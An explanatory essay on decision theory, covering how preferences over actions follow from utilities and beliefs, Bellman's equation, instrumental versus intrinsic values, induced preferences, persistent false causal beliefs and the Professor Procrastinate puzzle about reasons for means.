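# Forming preferences over actions from preferences over their consequences

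## What it means to prefer an action for its consequences

People often want to do something only because of what they expect it to lead to. Someone swallows a bitter medicine to get well, or sits through law school to become a judge. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophers, economists and statisticians, studies how such preferences fit together with an agent's beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Anyone who knows what an agent values and what it expects its actions to lead to can work out which actions it ought to prefer. It is also possible to infer what an agent values from the actions it prefers, but this is much harder.

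### Actions, outcomes and utilities

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher, so a person can prefer tea to coffee while disliking both. Most philosophers take the ranking to be a state of mind that helps explain what people choose. Some economists have held instead that "preferences are just patterns in choice-behavior", as Beck (2024) puts it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, though Beck rejects this view. One difficulty for it, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, is that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as winning one lottery prize and winning another.

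An action is something the agent can choose to do. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. The outcome of an action usually also depends on facts outside the agent's control. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone going for a stroll can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Without the umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. With the umbrella, it is merely comfortable in either case. The person has no feelings about umbrellas as such, so whether to carry one depends on how bad a soaking would be and how likely rain seems.

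Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. A traveller might like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, with Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff represent these preferences correctly, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Both scales preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which is the only information the utilities contain. A utility of 4 means nothing by itself and can't be compared with another person's 4.

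### The penicillin example

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, works through a very small decision. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or withhold it. There are two outcomes, that she lives (utility 1) and that she dies (utility 0). He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The standard rule for combining these numbers is to prefer the action with the highest expected utility:

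EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. For a given action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

EU(give) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(withhold) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The brother prefers to give the penicillin. His calculation assigns utilities only to his sister's living and dying, and the drug matters only because it affects the probabilities of those outcomes.

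Suppose now that he believes penicillin causes pneumonia and going without it is the cure. Yudkowsky gives no figures for this case, but the simplest way to supply them is to swap the two chances of survival. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so he now prefers to withhold it. The utilities are still 1 and 0, so he wants the same outcome as before, and just as much. He could also believe that the drug does nothing.

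| What the brother believes | Chance she lives if he gives it | Chance she lives if he withholds it | His preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin cures | 0.9 | 0.3 | Give |
| Penicillin does nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | Indifferent |
| Penicillin harms | 0.3 | 0.9 | Withhold |

The idea that people prefer some actions for their consequences is old. Hume argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Desire or aversion provides the impulse, and reason only directs it. When people expect pleasure or pain from an object, they feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and "these emotions extend themselves to the causes and effects of that object", as far as reason and experience reveal them. Hume later applies this to means. If I will certain actions only because I think they cause some good, then once I find out that they do not, "they must become indifferent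 to me".

Hume's phrase covers more than the expected utility rule does. The rule carries value from an outcome back to whatever would cause it, but not forward to the outcome's own effects. The brother wants his sister to live, for example, but he need not want the hospital bill that will follow. Hume was describing how feelings spread in a mind, and they may well spread in both directions.

Because the example has only two outcomes, the comparison reduces to a single product:

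EU(give) − EU(withhold) = [P(lives | give) − P(lives | withhold)] × [u(lives) − u(dies)]

The first bracket represents the brother's belief about the drug, and the second represents his values. The product is 0.6 × 1 in the original case and −0.6 × 1 when the belief is reversed. Only the sign of the second bracket affects the choice, so a brother who cares a lot and one who cares a little will both give the penicillin.

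Once there is a third outcome, a ranking of outcomes is no longer always enough to choose an action. Suppose the sister could also survive with lasting damage, and a doctor offers one treatment certain to leave her damaged and another with even odds of full recovery and death. Two brothers might agree that full recovery is best and death worst, and still choose differently, because one puts damaged survival above 0.5 on a scale from death at 0 to full recovery at 1, and the other puts it below. This is why, as Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* notes, an agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to needs utilities, not just an ordering of outcomes.

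### Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it for what it leads to

The brother's preference that his sister live is intrinsic because it does not depend on beliefs about what her living will lead to. His preference for giving her penicillin is instrumental because it depends on what he believes penicillin does. (Some authors call the first kind "terminal" and the second "extrinsic".) *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a person who eats fish rather than meat because they believe avoiding meat will lower their cholesterol, not because they like fish better. People can also have intrinsic preferences for things that are impossible. As the paper points out, someone who is terminally ill can still prefer to be healthy.

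In ordinary life, instrumental preferences come in chains. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume concludes that the chain has to stop somewhere, at something desirable on its own account. He adds that the man might also say he needs his health to do his job, he needs the job for money, and money buys pleasure. So one preference can belong to two chains, and a person who loses one of the reasons for it may keep it because of the other.

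The brother can value his sister's life for itself and still refuse to give her the penicillin if saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His refusal might seem to show that his wish for her to live depends on its consequences, and so is instrumental. Yudkowsky answers this objection by describing outcomes more fully than just "she recovers". "She recovers and life goes on" and "she recovers and the Earth is gone" are different outcomes with different utilities. The brother can value her life for itself in both, but in the second something else outweighs it.

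Yudkowsky acknowledges a drawback of this repair. If every action leads straight to a complete outcome, instrumental values disappear from the description. We can no longer say that the penicillin was worth giving because it would kill the bacteria, and that killing the bacteria was worth doing because she would then recover. Saying that requires a description of how events lead to other events, which also makes it possible to plan over several steps. But Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against adding up the instrumental values of all the events along the way, because the sum may count the same value more than once. When people open a car door in order to drive somewhere, opening the door and driving both get their value from reaching the same destination.

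### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a description of the required kind. It consists of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if someone has connected the gas. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and is otherwise 0. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat in place and the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

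An intervention sets one variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, someone might douse the grill in kerosene and set it alight, which fixes the flame at 1 regardless of the knob's setting. In the model, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame, and every other equation stays the same. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Randomised drug trials aim to do the same thing. In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a coin flip determines who takes it, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does, as they normally would.

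On a causal view of choice, an action is an intervention that sets a variable to a particular value. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) uses this view to define an action's expected utility. The agent is unsure about some background facts and assigns a probability to each possible combination of them. For each combination, the equations in the causal model determine what would happen if the agent took the action. The action's expected utility is the average utility of these outcomes, weighted by the probabilities.

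The penicillin numbers can come from a model like this. Suppose the brother thinks there is a 30% chance that the infection will clear up by itself, a 60% chance that it will clear up only with penicillin, and a 10% chance that nothing will help. If he sets the variable "penicillin" to "given", his sister lives in the first two cases, so her chance of survival is 0.9. If he sets it to "withheld", she lives only in the first, so her chance is 0.3. All of the drug's instrumental value comes from the 60% case, because it makes no difference in the other two. On this reading, P(o | a) is the chance of an outcome if the agent brings the action about. This can differ from how often the outcome occurs among people who act that way, because some actions are signs of an outcome without causing it.

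### The same choice seen from outside

If a nurse sees the man give his sister penicillin and knows nothing else about him, the obvious explanation is that he wants her to live and believes the drug works.

He may also want the family to see him helping. If his relatives are standing around the bed, and he assigns a utility of 1 to "they see me help" and 0 to its absence, then giving the drug is certain to yield 1 and withholding it is certain to yield 0. He therefore gives it, based on a calculation that doesn't include his sister's recovery.

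Or he may want her dead and falsely believe that penicillin is likely to kill her. He assigns 1 to her death and 0 to her survival, and thinks she has a 0.3 chance of living with the drug and 0.9 without it. Giving it has an expected utility of 0.7 and withholding it 0.1. The difference is 0.6, the same as for the loving brother, because both brackets in the product change sign, which leaves the product unchanged. Even if the nurse could measure perfectly how strongly he prefers giving the drug, on these scales, she could not tell from that whether he wants his sister to live or die.

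The inverse problem is to recover an agent's utilities from its choices or from its preferences over actions. People often get this wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, both sides of the gun control debate may want less crime but disagree about whether a ban would reduce it. Each side judges the other's preferred policy by its own beliefs about the effects, and concludes that its opponents want people to die.

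Another mistake is to confuse the value of a choice with what the agent values. A philosopher who believes everyone is selfish may say that a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky objects that this confuses expected utility, which actions have, with utility, which outcomes have. Her action can rank highest simply because she assigns a high utility to her son being alive, so her choice isn't evidence that she wanted a feeling.

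It would help the nurse to ask whether the man would still give the drug with nobody in the room, or after a doctor had explained what it does. Yudkowsky thinks that people can often trace their own values with "would you do X if Y" questions, though he also thinks the exercise is full of pitfalls. Halpern and Piermont show that if an agent's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, including preferences over conditional interventions such as "if the fever rises, give penicillin, otherwise wait", then some combination of a causal model, probabilities and utilities accounts for all of them. They also work out when the causal model is unique. But using their result this way requires a ranking of every such intervention, and the nurse has seen only one choice.

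A choice of this kind depends on the agent's utilities, its beliefs about what each action would bring about, and a decision rule that turns these into a choice. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences makes a similar division for complex choices, such as what to study at university, and contrasts them with picking one of two sweets, which may involve only liking one more. Maximising expected utility is only one possible decision rule. A man who gives his sister penicillin because their mother always gave it for a cough may have the same utilities and beliefs as the loving brother, but he doesn't use them to make his choice.

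## A trip to buy chocolate: working values back from a goal

The brother with the penicillin had a single decision to make, but most goals take several steps, and each step gets its value from the next. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away sells it. The shopper can drive there after getting into the car, get in by opening the door, and open the door with the keys, so the shopper pockets the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate. The shopper puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza.

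People do this without arithmetic, but made-up numbers make it easier to see how a change at the far end of the chain affects the value of the keys.

### Starting from the end

Suppose that chocolate has a utility of 10, the shop has a 0.8 chance of having any, the shopper has a 0.95 chance of arriving, and the trip costs 2 in petrol and effort. Staying at home is worth 0. The shopper can start with the chocolate and work backwards:

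Being at the shop = 0.8 × 10 = 8

Setting out = 0.95 × 8 − 2 = 5.6

Setting out is worth more than staying at home, so the shopper goes. If picking up the keys and opening the car door have no drawbacks and never fail, each of those steps is also worth 5.6.

After the radio report, being at the shop is worth 0 × 10 = 0, and setting out is worth 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2. Only one probability has changed, but the value of every earlier step depends on it.

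The keys are now worth 0 rather than −2, because someone holding car keys can still stay at home. An action is worth what it leads to, and a situation is worth as much as the best action available in it. Suppose ordering the pizza is worth 4 after paying for it. Before the earthquake, the shopper could expect 5.6 with the keys and 4 without them, so the keys added only 1.6. After the earthquake, they add nothing, because the pizza is the better choice either way.

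Vaguer news might lower the chance of finding chocolate without ruling it out. If that chance is p, setting out is worth 9.5p − 2. This beats doing nothing if p is above about 0.21, but beats the pizza only if p is above about 0.63.

### Bellman's equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the general form of this calculation in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], summed over all next situations s′

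- V(s) is the value function: the total utility the agent can expect from situation s onwards if it acts well.
- "max over a" means that the agent works out the bracket for each available action and takes the highest result.
- r(s, a) is the reward function, the utility gained or lost straight away by taking action a in situation s. For setting out, it is −2.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility for each step of delay. The calculation above used 1, so waiting cost nothing.
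- P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, such as the 0.95 chance of reaching the shop.
- V(s′) is the value of that next situation, which the agent works out with the same equation.

With a discount factor of 0.9 for each stage of the trip, being at the shop would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Setting out would be worth −2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 7.2, or about 4.16. The −2 is not discounted because the shopper incurs it immediately.

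The equation can be solved even though V appears on both sides. If the problem has a last step, the agent can start there, where there are no later values to work out, and move backwards, which is called backward induction. If the problem goes on for ever, a discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite. Someone who gains 9 every day, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, has V = 9 + 0.9V, so V = 90.

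Working backwards also saves effort. A plan of ten steps with three possible acts at each step allows 59,049 different sequences, and Yudkowsky points out that a planner who treats each whole sequence as one action has to consider them all separately. If only four situations can arise at each step, the equation requires at most 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 evaluations. (Economists also run the recursion in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour, as they did with a mechanic who replaced bus engines.)

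The equation can give value to actions that only bring information. Suppose the shopper could first phone the supermarket and ask whether it has chocolate. The answer is yes with probability 0.8, and the trip is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5. If the answer is no, the shopper stays at home and gets 0. The expected utility is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 with the call and 5.6 without it. The call is worth 0.4 because it avoids a wasted trip, which has a utility of −2, in the 20% of cases where the shop has run out.

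### Adding up and storing instrumental values

In the original example, chocolate is worth 10, being at the shop 8 and setting out 5.6. Their total of 23.6 is meaningless because it counts the chocolate three times, once at full value and twice with a reduction for risk. The shopper can gain at most 8, which is 10 for the chocolate minus 2 for the trip.

This mistake can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a neighbour would certainly provide the same chocolate for free. Asking the neighbour is worth 10, while driving to the shop is worth only 5.6. But adding up the values along each chain gives 10 + 10 = 20 for the neighbour and 23.6 for the shop. The shop's total is higher because the trip has more steps.

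We can add up the utilities the agent gains or loses at each step. The shopper loses 2 on the trip and has a 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 chance of gaining 10, which gives −2 + 7.6 = 5.6 again. Bellman's equation computes the same sum in stages by including the value of the next situation in the value of the present one. Adding those two values together would count the later utilities twice.

A similar problem arises with the value that a whole gets from its parts. Pruss (2021) discusses a gold statue with no artistic merit, which can't be worth more than the gold in it if all its value comes from the gold. Adding the statue's value to the gold's would be like saying that a sculptor who makes ten pounds of gold into a statue has added ten pounds of weight to the world. Pruss thinks this is a difficulty for simple theories on which people should maximise the total value of everything, though he allows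 that there may be an overall value that isn't such a sum. Expected utility theory avoids the difficulty by assigning utilities to complete outcomes.

Instrumental values are still useful to remember. A shopper who knows that being at the supermarket is usually worth 8 doesn't have to think about chocolate stocks every time. Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as an aid to planning that works when one thing reliably leads to another, however the first thing comes about. When that link fails, the planner has to drop the stored value and calculate again. For example, being in the car is normally a good way to get to the shop, but a shopper wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

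A shopper who heard about the earthquake but kept using the stored value of 8 would still calculate 0.95 × 8 − 2 = 5.6 and drive to a shop with no chocolate. Similarly, rats sometimes keep working for a food after it stops being worth eating.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who talk about goals in the abstract often forget that instrumental values depend on these links. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, because starving creatures don't reproduce, but people may suppose it would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. Humans likewise open car doors to get out of their cars without valuing open doors for their own sake, and they don't keep opening them when it serves no purpose.

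### Why a good goal can have a bad plan

An agent that could solve Bellman's equation for the whole world would not need goals, because it would know the best action in every situation. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, argues that no real agent can do this. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered, they would combine into 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. So people choose a goal, a partial description of how they want the world to be, and look for plans that would achieve it. The goal narrows the search to plans that have some chance of being worthwhile.

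A plan can achieve a valuable goal and still be a bad plan. In Pollock's example, an agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers to provide one if the agent eats a dill pickle first. Suppose the ice cream is normally worth 6 and eating the pickle is worth −3. The plan would be worth 3 if the pickle didn't affect the ice cream's value. But ice cream is much less enjoyable straight after a pickle. If it is then worth only 2, the plan is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent should refuse.

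The pickle therefore makes the plan worse in two ways. It is unpleasant in itself, which Pollock would call an execution cost, and it lowers the value of the goal. Plans can also have good side effects. Pollock adds that the value of a plan depends on the agent's other plans, so the agent has to evaluate them together. If the shopper is already driving past the supermarket to collect a parcel, stopping for chocolate takes almost no extra effort.

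Bellman's equation can handle the pickle if the description of the situation includes it, much as a fuller description of the outcome dealt with the black hole. But each added detail multiplies the number of situations, which is why agents needed goals.

Pollock avoids this by having the agent store values for simple things and assume that they normally add up, with separate entries for combinations where they don't. If 150 simple things matter to an agent, this takes about 300 entries, whereas a ranking of the combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰. The agent also has to avoid double counting when two stored combinations overlap. If ice cream with fudge is worth 8, ice cream with nuts 7, and plain ice cream 6, then ice cream with both is worth 8 + 7 − 6 = 9. The 6 is subtracted because the first two values both include the ice cream.

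This method adds and subtracts numerical values, so a preference ranking alone is not enough. An agent that knew only that it preferred fudge to nuts could not use it.

### Choosing the wine before knowing the dinner

Some preferences differ in form from the preferences they come from. Suppose a host has to buy the wine before learning whether the cook will serve fish or meat. White wine with fish and red wine with meat are each worth 1, and any other pairing is worth 0.

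| What the host expects | White wine | Red wine | Value of the better wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certainly meat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An even chance of either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The host is indifferent between fish for certain and meat for certain, and prefers either to an even chance of each. But if fish and meat each have a utility of 1, their average is also 1. No assignment of utilities to the two dinners can make the even chance worth less than both.

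The host's preferences between dinners break the independence axiom, one of the conditions that preferences must meet to fit expected utility. The axiom concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. According to *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019), someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after mixing each with a third lottery in the same proportion. The idea is that both mixtures share the third lottery, so it shouldn't affect which is better. Someone who is indifferent between the two original lotteries should likewise stay indifferent.

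We can test this on the host by replacing each dinner with an even chance of that dinner or fish. The fish dinner is still fish for certain, worth 1, but the meat dinner becomes the even chance of meat or fish, worth 0.5. The host was indifferent between the original dinners but now prefers the first to the second.

The violation can also occur without a tie. Suppose red wine with meat is worth 1.1, so the host prefers meat to fish. After the same mixing, fish for certain is worth 1 and the even chance of meat or fish is worth only 0.55 (the host buys red), so the host now prefers fish for certain.

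This is not irrational, since the host's preferences between complete outcomes, which include the wine as well as the dinner, satisfy the axiom. If p is the chance of fish, white wine is worth p and red wine is worth 1 − p. Each value changes at a steady rate as p changes, but the host picks whichever wine is worth more. The value of the prospect therefore falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5, where the host switches from red to white, and then rises again. The argument for the axiom does not account for the fact that adding some chance of fish can change which wine is worth buying.

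Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studied induced preferences, which agents have because they must act before some uncertainty resolves. They proved that if the underlying preferences fit expected utility, the induced preferences are quasiconvex in probabilities, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two.

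The expected utility of the mixture's best action is a weighted average of that action's expected utilities under the two lotteries. An agent facing either lottery alone could do at least as well by choosing the best action for that one. So the mixture can't be worth more than the weighted average of the two lotteries, which can't be higher than the better one. There is no loss when the same action is best for both. A host facing a 0.6 or a 0.8 chance of fish would buy white wine in either case, so mixing those two prospects equally gives 0.7, exactly the average.

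Ergin and Sarver (2015) explain in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* that, in the preferences Kreps and Porteus studied, the early action doesn't change how the agent ranks what comes later. Machina's model allows this change, so it can describe the host, who prefers fish after buying white wine and meat after buying red.

Ergin and Sarver also describe a student who may have to buy a house before learning which of two schools has a place. The student prefers school B wherever the house is, but wants to live near the school they attend. Suppose B is worth 4 with a house nearby and 3 without, while A is worth 2 with a house nearby and 1 without. At even odds, buying near either school gives an expected utility of 2.5. Learning the school before buying raises this to (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so the early news is worth 0.5. The independence axiom still holds here,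 because the student always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of B.

Early news would also be worth 0.5 to the host, who could then always buy the right wine. An even chance of fish or meat that resolves before the purchase therefore differs from one that resolves afterwards. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes that the kind of preferences Kreps and Porteus introduced satisfy the independence axiom once the lotteries include the time at which the uncertainty resolves. The student's preferences fit this description. The host's satisfy the axiom only for mixtures that resolve before the purchase, because with later ones the host still has to buy the wine without knowing whether it will be fish or meat.

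These results make it harder to infer what people value. Someone might want to know now whether they will be promoted years from now, even though they can't save or borrow until then. An economist who sees no use for the information may conclude that the person values early news for its own sake. Ergin and Sarver point out that the person may be taking some action that the economist can't see, such as buying furniture to suit the expected income or preparing mentally for disappointment. The person would then want early news for instrumental reasons.

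Milne and Kelsey, in *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, consider someone who obeys Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for maximising expected utility with one's own probabilities. If this person can take hidden actions that influence how likely the outcomes are, an outsider may think that the person's probabilities don't add up properly.

People seem to dislike some mixtures. *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences* (Sarver, 2018) discusses evidence that people will typically pay much less than half the price of full insurance for a policy with only a 50% chance of paying out after a loss. Sarver's model treats them as if they were choosing how cautious to be, within limits, to suit the risk they face. The model can reproduce their behaviour, but this doesn't prove that they are making a hidden choice, because they may just find unreliable insurance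 unpleasant.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

To work backwards, an agent needs a list of what could happen. Cadilhac and colleagues argue that people sometimes have to act without one, as in *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players trade resources. One player can offer another wood for clay, and promise wheat later if the other player doesn't block them. Because players can attach any conditions they like to a promise, the number of possible trades is unlimited, and nobody can draw up the complete tree of moves that backward induction requires. Players have to think about a small part of the tree, without knowing which parts their opponents are thinking about.

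Failing to think of a possible offer is a more serious problem than not knowing whether a shop has chocolate. The shopper can give a probability of 0.8 to the shop having chocolate, but a player can't give any probability to an offer that has never occurred to them, and may have to work out their preferences again when someone makes it.

Cadilhac and colleagues think discovering a new outcome can also change intrinsic preferences. They imagine a woman who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish dish, but still prefers fish to soup without turmeric. On their view, her old ranking has changed rather than just gained a new item, because it put fish above soup in every case she could imagine.

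The example can also be read as a change of belief. Pollock distinguishes desiring something from liking it once you have it, and says desires often work like predictions. In one of his examples, a woman longs to travel abroad partly because she expects to enjoy the food, then finds she hates it. The woman with the soup may have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much she could like soup. On either reading, she couldn't have included turmeric in her calculation beforehand.

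Cadilhac and colleagues propose that agents plan with a small, provisional set of preferences, covering only the factors they know about and think relevant, and add new possibilities when the evidence makes them necessary. These preferences are enough to choose a move in the game, though the agent may have to reverse the choice after an unexpected offer.

### When false beliefs survive

The calculation also relies on the agent's beliefs about causes. A shopper who wrongly believes the car will start assigns the wrong value to setting out, but soon discovers the mistake. Other false beliefs last much longer. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) ask when an agent's own actions will reveal that its causal model is wrong.

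Their agent is unsure which causal model is true and repeatedly chooses an intervention. Each time, it observes some of the results and updates its beliefs. It values actions with a version of Bellman's equation:

Val(a, beliefs) = average of [ utility now + δ · best Val next time, with updated beliefs ]

The equation averages over the causal models the agent considers possible and over the background conditions, weighted by their probabilities. δ is the discount factor. "Best Val next time" is the value of the best action available after the agent has learned from the present one. The equation therefore counts the usefulness of information as well as the immediate result, as with the phone call to the supermarket.

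In a steady state, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and what it observes afterward doesn't change those beliefs. The agent then has no reason to act differently next time.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a governor in colonial India who tried to reduce the number of cobras by paying for dead ones. In their model, the snake population is 1 without a bounty. Each unit of snakes lowers the governor's payoff by 2, and the bounty lowers it by 1. The governor believes the bounty will make people hunt the snakes until none are left, so he expects a payoff of −1 with it and −2 without it. But people also start breeding cobras to collect the money, and many escape. The population rises to 2, and the governor's payoff is −2 × 2 − 1 = −5.

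His original model gave this result a probability of zero, so he can't explain it by adjusting his confidence in that model and has to adopt another. Halpern and colleagues suppose that he switches to the true model, which includes the breeding, and withdraws the bounty. He is then in a steady state with correct beliefs.

They contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. The tribe expects a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it, so they always perform it. The sun then rises, which both their model and the true model predict, so the evidence never changes their beliefs. They would discover their mistake if they skipped the ritual once.

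The value of information doesn't give the tribe's members a reason to skip a ritual either. The shopper had a reason to phone the supermarket because the answer could have been yes or no. The tribe's members are certain what would happen after a missed ritual, so they expect to learn nothing by skipping one.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent who suspects that its beliefs are incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. It assigns each action some chance of leading to an outcome it can't foresee, and guesses how much such an outcome would be worth. To see how strong the suspicion would have to be, suppose that a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual is worth −1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day. Performing the ritual for ever is worth 90. If the tribe skips it once, loses that day's sunrise as expected and then goes back to the ritual, the total is 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the tribe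 discovers that the ritual is unnecessary, it can have sunrises without the ritual, worth 100 in total.

If the tribe guesses this last figure correctly and thinks that only skipping the ritual could surprise it, skipping is worth trying when the chance of a surprise is above 9/19, or about 47%. A slight doubt would not be enough, because the tribe thinks it is risking a day without sunlight.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent whose possible beliefs include the true model will eventually reach a steady state if the environment has no randomness. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one model, and there are only finitely many. The beliefs it settles on may still be false, as the tribe example shows.

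When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it repeatedly chooses left or right, and in fact each succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two theories. On one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and on the other these figures are swapped. If it believes right is better, it chooses right and succeeds about half the time, which is what the other theory predicts. Eventually it changes its mind and switches to left, but it succeeds about half the time there too, which supports the first theory, so it switches back. It keeps switching for ever because it never considers that left and right might be equally good.

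## Professor Procrastinate: when a reason for an end is a reason for the means

The shopper's plan could fail because of the car or the supermarket, but not because the shopper gave up halfway. People often don't finish what they start, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) pose a puzzle about this in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to write the review, which requires accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly keep putting the review off and never write it.

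If Professor Procrastinate accepts, the book will probably get no review, since the editor will stop looking for someone else. Yet he ought to write the review, which seems to imply that he ought to accept. The case tests the common assumption that a reason to achieve something is also a reason to do what it requires. Philosophers call this the transmission of reasons from ends to means.

### Principles of transmission

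A reason in this sense is something that counts in favour of an action. Other reasons can outweigh it, and what a person ought to do depends on how they all balance out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several simple principles of transmission. The two main ones are:

- Necessary means: if you ought to do E, and you can't do E without doing M, then you ought to do M.
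- Sufficient means: if you ought to do E, and doing M is enough to achieve E, then you ought to do M.

Both have weaker versions, in which a reason for E is only some reason for M, and intermediate versions, in which it is an equally strong reason for M.

Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, defends the "facilitative principle". If people have an undefeated reason for an action (roughly, one that no stronger reason overrides), they have a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the possible plans that would help them do it. Someone visiting a friend in Covent Garden could go by underground, by bus, by taxi or on foot. None of these is necessary, but the visitor has a reason for each. After the visitor takes the bus, the reasons for the others lapse.

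### Four difficulties

Some means are too costly or objectionable to take. If I ought to take a job in Alaska, flying there is a sufficient means, but the flight might cost more than I would earn, and a merchant ship might take me for free. In that case, I ought not to fly. Perhaps I still have some reason to fly, but the cost outweighs it. This answer is harder to accept when the means is terrible. Raz mentions killing one's aunt to get the fare for a bus ride home, and it seems odd to say that wanting to get home is any reason to do that.

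Raz thinks such reasons can exist even when there are strong reasons against the action, because whether there is a reason for an action normally doesn't depend on the reasons against it. He suggests that mentioning the reason sounds wrong because people who say "there is a reason" usually mean a fairly weighty one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gertken and Kiesewetter (2021) for objections to this explanation. One weakness is that many listeners would still deny that a bus fare is a reason for murder, even if the speaker made clear that they were counting every reason, however tiny. The alternative is to be stricter about means that aren't necessary. A reason to get home would then be a reason to take some means of getting home, but not a separate reason for each possible means. It would favour a particular step only if that step were part of the best way of getting there.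 Someone who takes a slower bus still acts for a reason, because taking it is one way of doing what they have reason to do.

Another difficulty comes from applying a principle repeatedly. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means to baking a loaf, so he seems to have a reason to bake a giant loaf too. But that would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake.

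Using the necessary and sufficient principles in turn gives even stranger results. Suppose I have a reason to post a letter. I can't post it without making it true that I either post it or burn it, and burning it is enough to make that true, so my reason to post the letter becomes a reason to burn it. Bedke (2017) avoids this in *Ends to Means* by deriving every reason for a means directly from an ultimate end, never from another means.

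Procrastinate illustrates the problem of improbable success. The encyclopedia compares him with Professor Dispatch, who is in the same position except that he would very probably write the review. Both must accept in order to write it, so the necessary means principle implies that both ought to accept. But Dispatch seems to have much more reason to accept, and it may not be true that Procrastinate ought to.

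Finally, some means are superfluous. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gives Drug 2, it will neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which will relieve the pain instead. Giving Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but the patient would get the same relief without it. Any trouble involved in giving Drug 2, however slight, is enough to decide against it. This suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a small reason that the trouble outweighs.

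### How much reason reaches the means

These examples suggest that the reason for a means depends on how much the means improves the chance of the end. Philosophers have measured this improvement in several ways.

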